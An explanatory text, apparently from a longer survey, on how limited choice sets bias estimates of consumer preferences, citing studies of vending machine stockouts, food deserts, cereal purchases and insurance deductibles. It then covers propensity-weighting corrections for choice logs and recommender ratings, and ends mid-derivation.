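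A firm can learn more by making the default easier to refuse. Suppose the gift shop replaces a hidden menu with a large button. The share of customers who have wrapping falls from 90 to 80 percent when wrapping is the default, and rises from 40 to 45 percent when it isn't. Consistent customers now make up 65 percent of the total instead of 50, and those who consistently choose wrapping make up 45 percent instead of 40. Of the 15 percent who have started to choose for themselves, only a third want wrapping, compared with 80 percent of those who already did. These conclusions hold only if the button makes choosing easier without changing what people want. The firm still doesn't know what the 35 percent who follow the default want.

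The search-engine model shows how misleading it can be to assume that everyone resembles the consistent people. Of its 1,000 Chrome users, 542 would use Google under either default and 13 would use Bing under either, so the formula implies that 98 percent of consistent users prefer Google, which is correct in the model. But of the 445 who use whichever search engine is the default, only 278, or 62 percent, would prefer Google if they knew both search engines.

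## Evidence on limits of money, time and stock

A Chrome user who prefers Bing can change a setting, but someone who wants a doughnut from a machine that has sold out of them has to buy something else or go without. Researchers can seldom remove this kind of limit for a random half of the population, so they mostly rely on natural variation, such as products that run out, shops that open and families who move house.

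### Vending machines that sell out

Suppose 10 people a day buy a doughnut from a vending machine and 7 buy a muffin when both are in stock. When doughnuts run out, 3 of the 10 doughnut buyers take a muffin and the other 7 buy nothing. If the machine has no doughnuts on 2 days out of 10, it sells 80 doughnuts (8 × 10) and 76 muffins (8 × 7 + 2 × 10) over the 10 days, so the two look almost equally popular. The sales record understates demand for doughnuts by 20 percent because it omits people who wanted one on the 2 days without stock. It overstates demand for muffins by about 9 percent because it includes people who bought one only as a second choice.

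*Demand Estimation Under Incomplete Product Availability* (Conlon and Mortimer, 2008) examines how large such errors are in practice, using data from 54 snack machines at Arizona State University. A wireless system reported each machine's sales and stock about every four hours during the spring terms of 2003 and 2004. Prices stayed the same and there were no promotions or special displays, so little changed from day to day except which products were in stock. Most products were out of stock no more than 2 or 3 percent of the time, but chocolate doughnuts were missing about a fifth of the time.

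Conlon and Mortimer estimated demand in three ways. The first followed the usual practice of assuming that every vending machine was always full. The second accounted for empty slots but discarded any four-hour period in which a product ran out, because they couldn't tell which sales came before the product ran out and which came after.

Their third method kept those periods and estimated the missing information. Suppose a machine has three doughnuts at noon and none at four o'clock, and sells five muffins in between. The method starts with a rough estimate of each product's popularity, works out how long three doughnuts would probably have lasted, and divides the muffin sales between the time before the doughnuts ran out and the time after. It then uses the divided sales to re-estimate each product's popularity, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

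The table gives the predicted weekly sales of a busy machine with all its products in stock.

| Product | Share of time out of stock | Assuming full machines | Discarding unclear periods | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate doughnuts | 18–21% | 8.8 | 9.9 | 10.6 |
| Ding Dongs (small chocolate cakes) | 14–16% | 7.7 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Pretzels | 7–8% | 9.9 | 9.6 | 10.7 |
| Snickers | under 1% | 20.1 | 18.5 | 20.2 |
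| Twix | under 1% | 15.0 | 13.5 | 15.0 |
| All 35 products | | 245 | 229 | 252 |

Assuming that the vending machines were always fully stocked understated demand for doughnuts by 18 percent but hardly affected the estimates for Snickers and Twix. The estimate of total sales was only 2.5 percent too low. The assumption overstated demand for products that stayed in stock only very slightly, because people who couldn't get their first choice switched to many different snacks or bought nothing. When a typical product sold out, sales of its closest substitute rose by only about 3 percent.

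Discarding the unclear periods made the total worse. Products tend to run out when many people are buying, so discarding those periods leaves the quieter ones. This selection bias lowered predicted sales even for products that almost never ran out.

The errors were larger when Conlon and Mortimer predicted what people would do if the two best-selling products in each of five categories were missing. A version of the model that groups snacks by category predicted that other salty snacks would replace 83 percent of the lost sales of pretzels and Sunchips if machines were assumed to be full, but only 21 percent once that assumption was corrected. An operator who relied on the first figure would expect to lose $2.41 a week in profit on salty snacks, while the corrected loss was $10.32. Across all categories the errors partly cancelled out, and the corrected loss was 8 to 12 percent larger than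 the uncorrected one, depending on the version of the model.

These are differences between estimates, since nobody knows the students' true preferences. The correction also relies on assumptions about how many people walked past each machine.

### Whether stockouts are random

Conlon and Mortimer point out in the published version, *Demand Estimation under Incomplete Product Availability* (2013), that stockouts can also help researchers because they show what people buy when a product is missing. The operator can make a stockout more or less likely, but given the starting stock, its timing depends on which customers happen to come by. By one estimate, a product that started with 5 units had about a 20 percent chance of running out within three days, compared with about 4 percent for a full column of 20 chocolate bars.

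But doughnuts run out because people buy them. If students in one building especially like doughnuts, the machine there will run out of them more often, and the people who find none left will be unusually keen on doughnuts. This would be choice set confounding, as in the pet shop example. Conlon and Mortimer assumed that the relative popularity of snacks was the same at every machine and hour. They found it very similar in the data, which gives the assumption some support.

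Time of day can cause the same problem. If morning and afternoon customers have different tastes and the doughnuts usually sell out around noon, a comparison of sales before and after they run out will mix the effect of the empty slot with the change in customers. Reports every four hours reduce this problem by letting an analyst compare shorter periods. A shop that counts its stock once a week would have much more difficulty.

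### Supermarkets in food deserts

Availability mattered much less for groceries. In the United States, poorer households buy less healthy food than richer ones, and poorer neighbourhoods have fewer supermarkets. Many people concluded that the lack of supermarkets was an important cause of the difference in diet, and governments spent millions of dollars to attract shops to "food deserts", neighbourhoods without a supermarket.

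In *Food Deserts and the Causes of Nutritional Inequality*, Allcott, Diamond and colleagues (2019) used a version of the US government's Healthy Eating Index to score the groceries of about 61,000 households a year, which scanned the barcodes of what they bought. The richest quarter of households scored 0.56 standard deviations higher than the poorest quarter, after adjusting for age and household size.

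Between 2004 and 2016, 6,721 supermarkets opened in the United States, including more than 1,000 in former food deserts, according to Route Fifty's *Eliminating Food Deserts Won’t Help Poorer Americans Eat Healthier* (2019). Allcott and colleagues compared each household's purchases before and after a supermarket opened within a ten-minute drive. A year after the opening, the new store's chain had gained about 2 percentage points of nearby households' grocery spending, and closer to 3 points in food deserts. The healthiness of their purchases hardly changed. In any one quarter, the researchers could rule out an improvement of more than about 0.02 standard deviations overall, or 0.05 in food deserts.

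The new shops took most of their sales from other supermarkets. Households in areas without a supermarket already drove to supermarkets elsewhere and bought 85 percent of their groceries there. Americans travel an average of 5.2 miles to shop, and people in food deserts travel nearly 7. Anyone who inferred these households' choice sets from the shops in their neighbourhood would therefore have left out most of the places where they shopped. The analyst who assumes that vending machines are fully stocked makes the opposite mistake and includes products that people couldn't buy.

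Supermarket chains open shops where they expect customers, and a neighbourhood that is growing richer may attract a new supermarket while its residents are also starting to eat better. Comparing neighbourhoods with and without supermarkets would therefore mix the effect of the shop with the effects of other changes in the neighbourhood. Allcott and colleagues instead followed the same households over time, and argued that a chain is unlikely to open a shop in the exact quarter when local tastes suddenly change. If chains did time openings this way, new shops would probably seem to improve diets more than they really do, so this timing can't easily explain an effect near zero.

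Thousands of households in the data also moved house, which changed both their shops and their neighbours. Those who moved to places with healthier groceries then bought slightly healthier food. Over the few years after a move, differences between places explained at most about 3 percent of the nutritional gap between rich and poor, and having more supermarkets nearby explained at most about 1.5 percent.

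Allcott and colleagues then used a model of grocery demand to estimate what the poorest quarter would buy with the same prices and products as the richest quarter. Equal prices alone made almost no difference. Equal prices and products together closed about 9 percent of the gap (7 to 12 percent in alternative versions of the model). The model allowed households to shift spending between types of food, such as from sweets to vegetables, but didn't predict how they would switch between products of the same type. The data also excluded restaurant meals and, for most households, loose fruit and vegetables.

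### What the other 90 percent contains

Allcott and colleagues attribute the remaining 90 percent or so to "demand", which in their model is whatever difference remains when prices and products are equal. That includes the effects of having less money, so the figure alone doesn't show that poor people like healthy food less.

One of the main results is that the poorest quarter would pay $0.43 per 1,000 calories for groceries with the highest health score instead of the lowest, while the richest would pay $1.14. In the model, what a household will pay for some feature of its food is

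willingness to pay = β / λ,

where β is how much the household values the feature and λ is how much it values an extra dollar. Suppose two households value healthy food equally, with β = 1.14, but an extra dollar is worth 1 to the richer household and 2.65 to the poorer one, which is behind on its rent. The richer household will pay $1.14 and the poorer one $0.43. The whole difference in what they will pay can therefore arise without any difference in how much they value healthy food.

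The detailed estimates suggest that the value of a dollar only partly explains the difference between the richest and poorest quarters. If it were the full explanation, the richest quarter's willingness to pay would be larger by the same factor for every feature. But the richest quarter would pay nearly three times as much as the poorest to avoid salt, and about the same for protein from meat. The poorest quarter would also pay a tiny amount for added sugar, while the richest would pay to avoid it, which a difference in the value of a dollar can't explain.

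Knowledge accounts for some of the rest. Differences in education were associated with about 20 percent of the relationship between income and demand for healthy food, and scores on a nutrition quiz with another 14 percent. These are correlations, so they don't show that teaching people about nutrition would change their shopping by that much. But a shopper who wants to eat well may still buy fruit juice because she thinks it is as healthy as fruit. Some Google users were similarly mistaken about Bing.

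Habit is harder to measure, because a family that moves near better shops and keeps buying the same food may like that food or may have got used to it when little else was nearby. Allcott and colleagues followed most movers for only a few years, and they cite a 2018 study by Hut that found a closer association with local eating patterns in the long run. Soft drink purchases changed sooner. When people moved to a county where Coke's share of Coke and Pepsi purchases was 10 percentage points higher, Coke's share of their own purchases rose by 1.6 points.

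Lower prices can also change what people buy. Equalizing prices had little effect in the model because poor households already faced much the same prices as rich ones, so that result doesn't show how they would respond if healthy food became cheaper. Allcott and colleagues simulated a subsidy for healthy groceries, available only to the poorest quarter of households. They estimated that $11 billion a year, or about $350 per household, would make these households' groceries as healthy as the richest quarter's. In the model, adding a supermarket within a ten-minute drive of every poor household had only as much effect as an $84 million subsidy. The $11 billion estimate needs to be confirmed by an experiment because it depends on a much larger price change than the model's data probably contain.

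### Too little time to look, cook or earn

Some of the apparent taste for healthy or unhealthy food may reflect how long food keeps or how much work it takes to prepare. When Allcott and colleagues added each product's shelf life and convenience to their model, the amount the poorest quarter would pay for the healthiest groceries fell from $0.43 to $0.20, and the amount for the richest quarter fell from $1.14 to $0.63. A parent who gets home at eight may buy a frozen pizza because it takes twelve minutes, and her receipt will look the same as a pizza lover's.

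People can also run out of time while choosing. Suppose someone has time to look at only 6 of 16 snacks, selected at random. She will see her favourite 37.5 percent of the time. Even if she takes it whenever she sees it, an analyst who assumes she considered all 16 will conclude that she usually prefers something else. With a few more seconds, she might choose it far more often, even though her tastes would be the same.

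Economists often treat working hours as a record of choices too, and use them to infer how people value free time compared with money. This works only if people can choose their hours. If a shop assistant works 25 hours a week because her manager won't give her more, an economist who treats those hours as her choice will overestimate how much she values free time. Her grocery receipts will also reflect her lower pay. Studying job changes doesn't fully solve the problem, because someone who moves to a job with longer hours may be moving for a better boss or a shorter commute.

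### Which cereals people consider

With groceries, an analyst may know what the shop sold but not which products a customer considered. Aguiar and Kashaev (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets*, tried to infer which breakfast cereals households considered from their repeated purchases. A household that keeps switching between the same two brands, for example, probably considers only those two. They used records of 47,509 American households that bought cereal on three consecutive shopping trips, and sorted the cereals into five groups: General Mills, Kellogg, Quaker, the shop's own brand and all others.

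They estimated that about 40 percent of households considered all five brands and about 16 percent considered only one. About 58 percent considered Quaker, compared with about 80 percent for each of the other brands. An analyst who assumed that every household considered all five would count every purchase by the roughly 42 percent who did not consider Quaker as a decision against it.

Aguiar and Kashaev found that this assumption also biased estimates of how people respond to prices. For example, suppose 100 households buy Kellogg, and 20 of them never consider anything else. Kellogg raises its price, and 20 of the other 80 switch to another brand. An analyst who assumes all 100 were comparing brands will conclude that a fifth of those comparing brands responded to the increase, when in fact a quarter did. Crawford and colleagues found that, for chocolate bars, different assumptions about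 which bars people were choosing from materially changed the estimated effects of price and advertising.

The estimated sets of cereals are fairly rough. In simulations with 2,000 households, Aguiar and Kashaev's method identified all five true sets in 64 percent of runs when the sets were small and simple, and in 29 percent when they varied more in size. The real data covered 34 local markets, averaging about 1,400 households each.

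The method can also lead researchers to mistake a preference for a limit, because it assumes that households in the same market that consider the same brands are equally likely to choose each of them. A household that compares all five cereals every week and always likes Kellogg best will therefore look like one that considers only Kellogg. If Quaker halved its price, the first household might switch, but the second wouldn't notice.

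## Corrections for choices made from a limited set

If the log had listed the cereals each household noticed, an analyst could have told the two Kellogg buyers apart. She could still have misjudged Kellogg's popularity if the shops displayed it mainly to people who already liked it. Researchers have corrections for both problems, and the simpler ones apply when the log lists every option.

### Weighting the records

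Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, imagines a food delivery app with two restaurants, Aki, which sells sushi, and Bella Napoli, which sells pizza. A third, Chiyo, then joins the app with sushi so expensive that nobody orders it. The app shows Chiyo to 90 percent of sushi lovers but only 10 percent of pizza lovers.

Suppose the app has 1,000 users, half of each kind, and each of them orders once.

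| Restaurants shown | Orders from Aki | Orders from Bella Napoli | Aki's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aki, Bella Napoli | 50 | 450 | 10% |
| Aki, Bella Napoli, Chiyo | 450 | 50 | 90% |

Half the users would choose Aki from either list, even though Chiyo seems to make Aki far more popular, much as the fish seemed to help sell dogs.

Tomlinson and colleagues correct such data with inverse propensity weighting. The propensity here is P(C | x), the chance that a person with recorded characteristics x would face the choice set C. If the log contains K different choice sets, each record gets the weight

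1 / (K × P(C | x)).

In the example, K is 2, and x is whether the user's past orders were for sushi or pizza. A sushi lover had a 10 percent chance of not seeing Chiyo, so an order from a sushi lover who didn't see it gets a weight of 1 / (2 × 0.1) = 5. A pizza lover had a 90 percent chance of not seeing it, so the weight is about 0.56. In the first row, the 50 orders from Aki and the 450 from Bella Napoli now each count as 250, which gives Aki its true share of 50 percent. The second row comes out the same way.

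To estimate a full model of choice, an analyst applies the same weights to the log-likelihood, which measures how well the model fits the recorded choices. She looks for the parameters θ that maximize

ℓ(θ) = Σ log P(i | C, θ) / (K × P(C | x)),

where the sum runs over all records and i is the option the person chose.

To see why this works, take a log of N records. On average, N × P(a) × P(C | a) × P(i | a, C) of them will show person a facing C and choosing i. Multiplying by the weight and adding up over people gives

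Σ N × P(a) × P(C | a) × P(i | a, C) / (K × P(C | x)) = (N / K) × Σ P(a) × P(i | a, C).

The propensity in the denominator cancels P(C | a) in the numerator. The remaining sum is the true share of people who would choose i if everyone faced C. A site that picked each person's choice set at random from the K sets would produce the same expected totals.

The argument needs two conditions:

- **Positivity:** every kind of person had some chance of facing each choice set. If the app never showed Chiyo to pizza lovers, the log would contain no such orders, and no weight could make up for them.
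- **Choice-set ignorability:** P(C | a, x) = P(C | x). Once the analyst knows x, knowing who the person is tells her nothing more about which options they faced. If the app also used the user's address, and people in some districts prefer sushi, weights based only on past orders would be wrong.

Choice-set ignorability is plausible if an algorithm picked the options and the analyst has all the data the algorithm used. It is much less plausible if people found the options by browsing, because age and sex don't explain why someone looked at some pairs of boots and not others.

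Even when positivity holds, the estimate can be unreliable. If only 1 in 100 pizza lovers saw Chiyo, each order from those who did would count as 50, and the estimate would depend heavily on a few people's choices.

### Adding personal characteristics

An analyst can instead put personal characteristics into the choice model itself, so that the utility of Aki, for example, depends on whether the user has ordered sushi before. This method, called regression, needs a different condition, preference ignorability:

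P(i | a, x, C) = P(i | x, C).

The recorded characteristics must now capture all the differences in people's tastes, whether or not they explain which options people saw. If they do, and the model's formula is right, the analyst gets accurate choice probabilities for each person, which weighting alone can't provide.

Preference ignorability is usually harder to satisfy. A hotel site might use the dates and party size to choose which hotels to show, and an analyst with the same data could calculate good weights. But those facts don't explain why one couple wants a pool and another wants a quiet street.

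Tomlinson and colleagues also combine the two methods by fitting a model with personal characteristics to weighted records. Statisticians call this "doubly robust" because it works if either method's conditions hold. If the choice model is right for every kind of person, weighting the records doesn't change what the estimates converge to. If the choice model is wrong but the weights are right, the weighted records still resemble records of randomly assigned choice sets, so the estimates reflect average choices. If both are wrong, the combination has no such guarantee. The weights also make its estimates noisier than those of regression alone.

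### Simulated choices, commuters and hotels

In a simulation with 20 items, Tomlinson and colleagues made a site increasingly likely to show people items they liked. The unweighted models got better at predicting further choices on the same site and worse at predicting choices from random sets. A firm that tested such a model only on its own log would therefore think the model was improving. Weighting made two of the models better at predicting choices from random sets. A model that included the right personal characteristics did well without weights.

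The first real data came from travel surveys of San Francisco residents. Among commuters who could drive alone, share a car or take public transport, 72 percent drove alone. Among those who could also cycle, 83 percent did. Researchers had used these surveys for years to test models of context effects, in which the options on offer change people's tastes, but it would be odd if the option of cycling made people want to drive more.

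The researchers who prepared the data had worked out each person's options from their survey answers. For example, they counted driving as an option for people with a licence and a car in the household, and walking for people who lived less than four miles from their destination. The options therefore depended on circumstances that also affect how people like to travel.

Adding context effects to a model of commuting that left out personal characteristics improved its log-likelihood by 85, far more than chance would explain. Once the model included personal characteristics, the improvement was only 20, with a p-value of 0.08, meaning that an improvement at least that large would occur about 8 percent of the time if there were no context effects. For shopping trips the p-value was 0.36. Choice set confounding can therefore account for most of the apparent effect, but a small context effect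 on commuters remains quite possible because 0.08 is close to the usual threshold of 0.05.

In Expedia's hotel searches, context effects remained highly significant even with personal characteristics accounted for. This was inconclusive because the recorded characteristics, such as the number of children in the party, are weak indicators of taste in hotels. Tomlinson and colleagues therefore tried weighting. They couldn't estimate a propensity for every possible list of hotels, so they modelled only the average features of each list, such as its mean price and star rating.

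Weighting sharply reduced the apparent dislike of high prices in all four models. They think this is because Expedia tends to show people hotels that already suit them, and people then pick the cheapest. If a family sees only four-star hotels near the beach, its booking can show that it cares about price, but not whether it cares about stars or the beach. In a random list, the cheapest hotel might be miles inland, and the family might pay more to avoid it.

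This is plausible, but Tomlinson and colleagues couldn't test it because they had no data on what the same travellers would have chosen from other lists. They did find that models fit the weighted data much better. Weighting improved the log-likelihood of the simplest model by about 53,000, while switching to the most elaborate model without weights improved it by only about 3,500. However, weighting also changes which searches count most, and those may have been easier to predict. A better test would show travellers randomly selected hotels and check whether the weighted model predicts their bookings more accurately than the unweighted one.

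If the log has no information about the people, their choice sets can hint at their tastes. Tomlinson and colleagues grouped visitors to an online shop by the categories of products they had viewed and fitted a separate model to each group. These models fit the purchases much better than a standard method that looks for groups in the purchases alone. The groups can improve predictions for people already in the log, but not for new customers.

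### Ranges from known choice sets

Wang shows how much an analyst can learn without any personal data, from how often each choice set appeared and what people chose from it. Let d(B, a) be the share of all users who faced choice set B and chose a. The share who would choose a if everyone faced the set A is then

- **at least** the sum of d(B, a) over every set B that contains all of A, and
- **at most** 1 minus the sum of d(B, b) over every set B that contains a, and every other option b in A that people chose from it.

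The first sum counts people who chose a when they could have had anything in A. The second counts people who turned down a for something else in A, and so wouldn't choose a from A.

In the delivery app, 500 of the 1,000 users chose Aki when they could have had Bella Napoli, and the other 500 did the reverse. If everyone saw just those two restaurants, Aki's share would be 50 percent. If everyone saw Chiyo too, it would be between 45 and 50 percent, because the 50 people who ordered from Aki without seeing Chiyo might have preferred Chiyo. So the analyst can be sure that adding Chiyo wouldn't raise Aki's share, even though Aki's share in the log is nine times as high among people who saw Chiyo as among those who didn't.

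The ranges are much less useful for a long catalogue. If only 1 percent of users saw a particular set, or a larger set that includes it, the lower limit for any option can't be above 1 percent. The limits also have sampling error. *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling* (2026) develops methods to measure it for choice sets that never appear in the data.

Wang can replace the range with a single answer if the same app operates in several cities where tastes differ. Suppose half the people in the first city love sushi and 80 percent do in the second. The analyst doesn't know this, but she knows that 5 percent of all users in the first city ordered from Aki without seeing Chiyo, and 45 percent ordered from Bella Napoli without seeing Chiyo. In the second city, the figures are 8 and 18 percent. Let g be the chance that the app shows a sushi lover the short list and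 h the chance that it shows it to a pizza lover. Dividing each figure by the right chance gives the share of people with that taste, and the shares in each city must add up to 1:

0.05 / g + 0.45 / h = 1
0.08 / g + 0.18 / h = 1.

The only solution is g = 0.1 and h = 0.9. The share who would choose Aki is then 0.05 / 0.1 = 50 percent in the first city and 0.08 / 0.1 = 80 percent in the second.

This requires at least as many cities as there are options in the set. The app must also follow the same rule in every city, and the rule must depend only on the app's prediction of what the person will choose from that list. If the company were trying out a new algorithm in one city, the answer would be wrong. Wang's paper is theoretical, so it doesn't show how often real companies follow such a rule.

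### Using past purchases to fill in the options

When a log doesn't list the options a customer had, Crawford and colleagues compare only those she must have had, which they infer from what she bought at other times. They call this group a "sufficient set".

The method relies on the softmax formula, in which the other teas a shop stocks don't change how often a shopper buys tea A relative to tea B. When she buys one of the two, the formula from the coffee example gives the chance that it is A. Suppose she buys A on 60 percent of visits, B on 30 percent and C on 10 percent. If the shop added a fourth tea and she bought it half the time, then under the formula she would buy A on 30 percent of visits and B on 15 percent, still a ratio of two to one. An analyst comparing A with B therefore doesn't need to know whether the fourth tea was in stock.

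The choice of purchases to include in the sufficient set depends on how the customer's options change. If the options stay the same, the analyst can include everything the customer ever bought. If the customer gradually discovers new products and never forgets any, the set on a given day can include only what she had bought by then. If a group of people share the same options, such as customers of one shop on one day, the set can include anything any of them bought. Crawford and colleagues suggest testing these assumptions against each other, since two valid sets should give similar estimates.

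The method needs repeated purchases by the same person, or purchases by several people who share the same options. If someone always buys the same tea, her purchases alone provide no information. The method goes wrong if the shop drops a product, because the analyst will treat a tea the customer bought in January as one she rejected in June. It also goes wrong if the fourth tea is nearly identical to A, because the new tea will take most of its sales from A and change the ratio. Crawford and colleagues describe versions for some models that allow the ratio to change. The method also assumes that the options don't depend on tastes missing from the data, so it can't correct for a recommender that uses information about the customer's tastes that the analyst lacks.

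Even correct estimates of preferences may not be enough to predict sales. *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (2026) discusses this point, which comes from Crawford and colleagues' survey. An analyst may know that people prefer A to B by two to one, but if she doesn't know how often they find A on the shelf, she can't predict how much of it they will buy or how much they would gain from a lower price.

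### Assuming a minimum number of options

Barseghyan and colleagues drop the assumption that options are unrelated to tastes, and accept a range of answers in return. In their study of car insurance, households could choose a deductible of $100, $200, $250, $500 or $1,000. The researchers assumed that each household had considered at least three of these, so it must have chosen one of its three favourites. For any group of deductibles G, this means that

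share who chose from G ≤ share with at least one of their three favourites in G.

The left side comes from the data. The right side depends on how cautious households are, so the researchers can test different assumed distributions of caution. For example, 4.6 percent of the 111,890 households chose the $1,000 deductible. If a distribution implies that only 3 percent would have it among their three favourites, that distribution can't be right.

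The $200 deductible shows why they think many households didn't consider every option. Moving from $100 to $200 cut the premium by the same amount as moving from $200 to $250. A typical household had an 8.8 percent chance of making a claim in a year, so the first move would cost it $8.80 a year on average and the second only $4.40. If the saving is large enough to justify the first move, it more than justifies the second. So either $100 or $250 was better than $200 for almost any household, yet 15.2 percent chose $200. Those households may not have seen or considered the better option.

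The results imply that a household with average caution would pay between $62 and $307, on top of the expected loss of $100, to avoid a 10 percent chance of losing $1,000. The data are therefore consistent with both low and much higher risk aversion. Two models with specific assumptions about how households came to consider their options gave much more precise estimates, of about $116 and $213. The precision came from those assumptions, and the data were inconsistent with the first model.

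The data can't confirm that every household considered at least three options. Three was the highest minimum that fit the data, and a lower minimum would widen the range. The range also widens if choices are partly random. When Barseghyan and colleagues allowed for random variation half as large as the typical price difference between neighbouring deductibles, they couldn't rule out that all the households were indifferent to risk.

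### Detecting inattention from price changes

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What do Consumers Consider Before they Choose?*, look for inattention in how people respond to prices. Someone who compares two insurance plans cares about the difference in price, so a $1 increase in one plan's price affects her choice the same way as a $1 cut in the other's. If everyone compares both plans, a $1 increase in the price of plan A therefore moves as many customers to plan B as a $1 increase in the price of B moves to A. Economists call this equality Slutsky symmetry.

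Inattentive customers can break the symmetry. Suppose 1,000 people have plan A as their default, 400 of them compare it with plan B, and 100 of those 400 choose B. If B's price rises by $1, 4 of those 100 people go back to A. If A's price rises by $1 instead, 4 people who were already comparing the plans move to B. But the increase also prompts 8 more people to compare the plans, and 2 of them choose B, so B gains 6 customers in total.

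Let μ be the share of people who compare the plans, s(A) and s(B) the plans' market shares, and p(A) and p(B) their prices. Then

∂ log μ / ∂p(A) = (1 / s(B)) × (∂s(B)/∂p(A) − ∂s(A)/∂p(B)).

In the example this is (6 − 4) / 100 = 2 percent, which matches the rise from 400 to 408 people. The analyst learns that attention grew by 2 percent, but not that it started at 400 people. To find the starting level, she can assume that everyone would compare the plans if A became expensive enough, or that attention follows a particular formula. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl extend the method to cases where people notice only some of the alternatives.

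They tested it on 149 Yale students, who each made 50 choices among goods from the university bookstore. There were ten goods, but each screen showed only some of them, and expensive goods were more likely to appear. The researchers then estimated the effect of price with and without using the record of what was on the screen:

| Method | Effect of a $1 increase on utility |
|---|---|
| Assuming students saw all ten goods | −0.054 |
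| Using the record of what they saw | −0.173 |
| Inferring what they saw from choices and prices | −0.157 or −0.196, depending on the estimation method |

The usual assumption made students seem less than a third as sensitive to price as they were. Expensive goods sold well because they were on the screen more often, but in the model those sales looked like a willingness to pay high prices. The new method came much closer without using the record of which goods were shown. This was a favourable test, though. The students' tastes didn't have to fit any formula, but the experimenters had chosen what to show with the same kind of formula that the method uses to model attention.

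Abaluck and Adams-Prassl then applied the method to Medicare Part D, the prescription drug insurance for older Americans, in which over 90 percent of returning customers keep their plan. Under a model that assumes full attention, this implies that people are very reluctant to leave their plans, and would move back if the government moved them to cheaper ones by default. When the model included inattention, moving everyone had almost no benefit on average, but moving only those who would save at least $300 had large benefits.

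The method needs prices that vary separately for each product, for reasons unrelated to demand. It can't detect inattention if price has no effect on attention, because people may then ignore most of their options and still respond symmetrically to price changes. It also attributes any asymmetry to inattention. If customers resent a price rise from their own insurer more than the same rise from a rival, their resentment will appear in the model as increased attention.

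### Weighting pairs of products

Chen and colleagues use weights to deal with options that the log doesn't list. They use the region, grape and price of each wine category j to estimate πⱼ, the chance that a customer comes across it. They then pair each category that the customer bought with one that the customer didn't. They assume that the chance of coming across both categories in a pair, j and k, is πⱼ × πₖ, and give the pair a weight of 1 / (πⱼ × πₖ). If customers come across one category half the time and the other a tenth of the time, the chance of both is 5 percent and the pair gets a weight of 20.

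This is wrong if the retailer shows the two wines together. Suppose they are always on the same page, which 10 percent of customers open. The chance of seeing both is 10 percent, but the formula gives 1 percent, so the pair gets ten times the weight it should.

A more serious problem is that Chen and colleagues had no record of what customers saw. They estimated what customers were likely to have seen from how often they had bought one category of a pair and not the other. A wine that many people buy because they like it can therefore be mistaken for one that many people come across, and the correction may remove some of the preference it is supposed to reveal.

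Chen and colleagues' model predicted new purchases better than a list of the most popular wines. With ten recommendations each, the model found an average of 9.1 percent of the new categories that a customer went on to buy, and the popularity list found 7.6 percent. But the model was also personalized, and they didn't report results for the same model without weights, so the improvement may have nothing to do with the correction.

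Weights also can't supply comparisons that nobody made. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) finds that a standard model's efficiency in learning from pairwise comparisons depends partly on how well those comparisons connect the items. If some customers compare only red wines and the rest compare only whites, no weighting of their choices will show whether people prefer red or white.

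| Method | Data needed | Main assumption | Quantity recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting by choice-set propensity | Options, choices and personal characteristics | The characteristics explain how options depend on the person | Average share choosing each option from a given set |
| Personal characteristics in the choice model | Options, choices and personal characteristics | The characteristics capture all differences in taste | Choice probabilities for each person |
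| Doubly robust combination | Same as above | At least one of the two assumptions above holds | Average shares, or individual probabilities if the second assumption holds |
| Ranges from known choice sets | How often each set appeared, and choices from it | People choose their favourite from the whole set | Range for the average share |
| Comparison of several markets | Same as above, from at least as many markets as options | One rule assigns options everywhere, based only on the predicted choice | Average share in each market |
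| Sufficient sets | Repeated purchases, or purchases by people with the same options | Past or shared purchases show what was available, and options don't depend on unrecorded tastes | Relative preferences among those options |
| Minimum number of options | Choices, prices and a full list of possible options | Everyone considered at least that many | Range for preferences |
| Asymmetric price responses | Choices, and separate price changes for each product | Only inattention causes asymmetry | Attention and preferences |
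| Weighted pairs of products | Purchases and product features | Coming across one product doesn't affect the chance of coming across another with given features | Relative preferences |

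## Corrections for clicks and ratings in recommender logs

The corrections for limited choice sets start from what a person picked out of a list. Engineers who build recommenders more often start from a mostly empty table of ratings, with a row for each user and a column for each item. People mostly rate films they have watched, and they mostly watch films they expect to like, so the average rating in the table is higher than it would be if everyone watched and rated everything.

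### Weighting each rating

Suppose a site wants to know how far its predicted ratings are from the true ones. Let δ(u, i) be the error for user u and item i, in stars. With U users and I items, the average error over the whole table is

R = Σ δ(u, i) / (U × I).

The site can calculate δ only where it has a rating. Let O(u, i) be 1 if it has one and 0 if it doesn't, and let P(u, i) be the propensity, here the chance that O(u, i) is 1. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, estimate R by

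R̂ = Σ [O(u, i) × δ(u, i) / P(u, i)] / (U × I).

The average of O(u, i) over all the logs the site might have collected is P(u, i). The two cancel, so each term has an expected value of δ(u, i) and the whole estimate has an expected value of R, which makes it unbiased. Weighting whole choice sets works the same way, except that each list has a propensity instead of each cell. Positivity must hold for every cell, but the ratings needn't be independent of one another, so the result still holds if people who rate one horror film tend to rate five more.

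Suppose two users, Ana and Ben, can each rate a horror film and a romance. Ana loves the horror film and hates the romance, and Ben is the opposite. Each has an 80 percent chance of rating the film they love and a 20 percent chance of rating the one they hate. One recommender predicts five stars for everything, and a more accurate one is always off by one star.

| User and film | True rating | Chance of a rating | Error of "always five" | Error of the careful recommender |
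|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, horror | 5 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Ana, romance | 1 | 0.2 | 4 | 1 |
| Ben, horror | 1 | 0.2 | 4 | 1 |
| Ben, romance | 5 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |

Over the whole table, the average error is 2 for "always five" and 1 for the careful recommender. If the site has thousands of users like Ana and Ben, eight in every ten ratings will be for films they love. The plain average of the recorded errors is then 0.8 for "always five" and 1 for the careful recommender, so the site would choose the worse one. Weighting counts each rating of a loved film as 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 ratings and each rating of a hated film as 1 / 0.2 = 5. Loved and hated films then have equal total weight, and the average errors are again 2 and 1.

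### Reducing the noise

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth in any one log. With only Ana and Ben, the weighted estimate for "always five" is 0 if neither rates the film they hate (64 percent probability), 5 if one of them does (32 percent) and 10 if both do (4 percent). The average is 2, but no single log gives that estimate.

If the ratings arrive independently, the variance of the estimate is

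Σ [δ(u, i)² × (1 − P(u, i)) / P(u, i)] / (U × I)².

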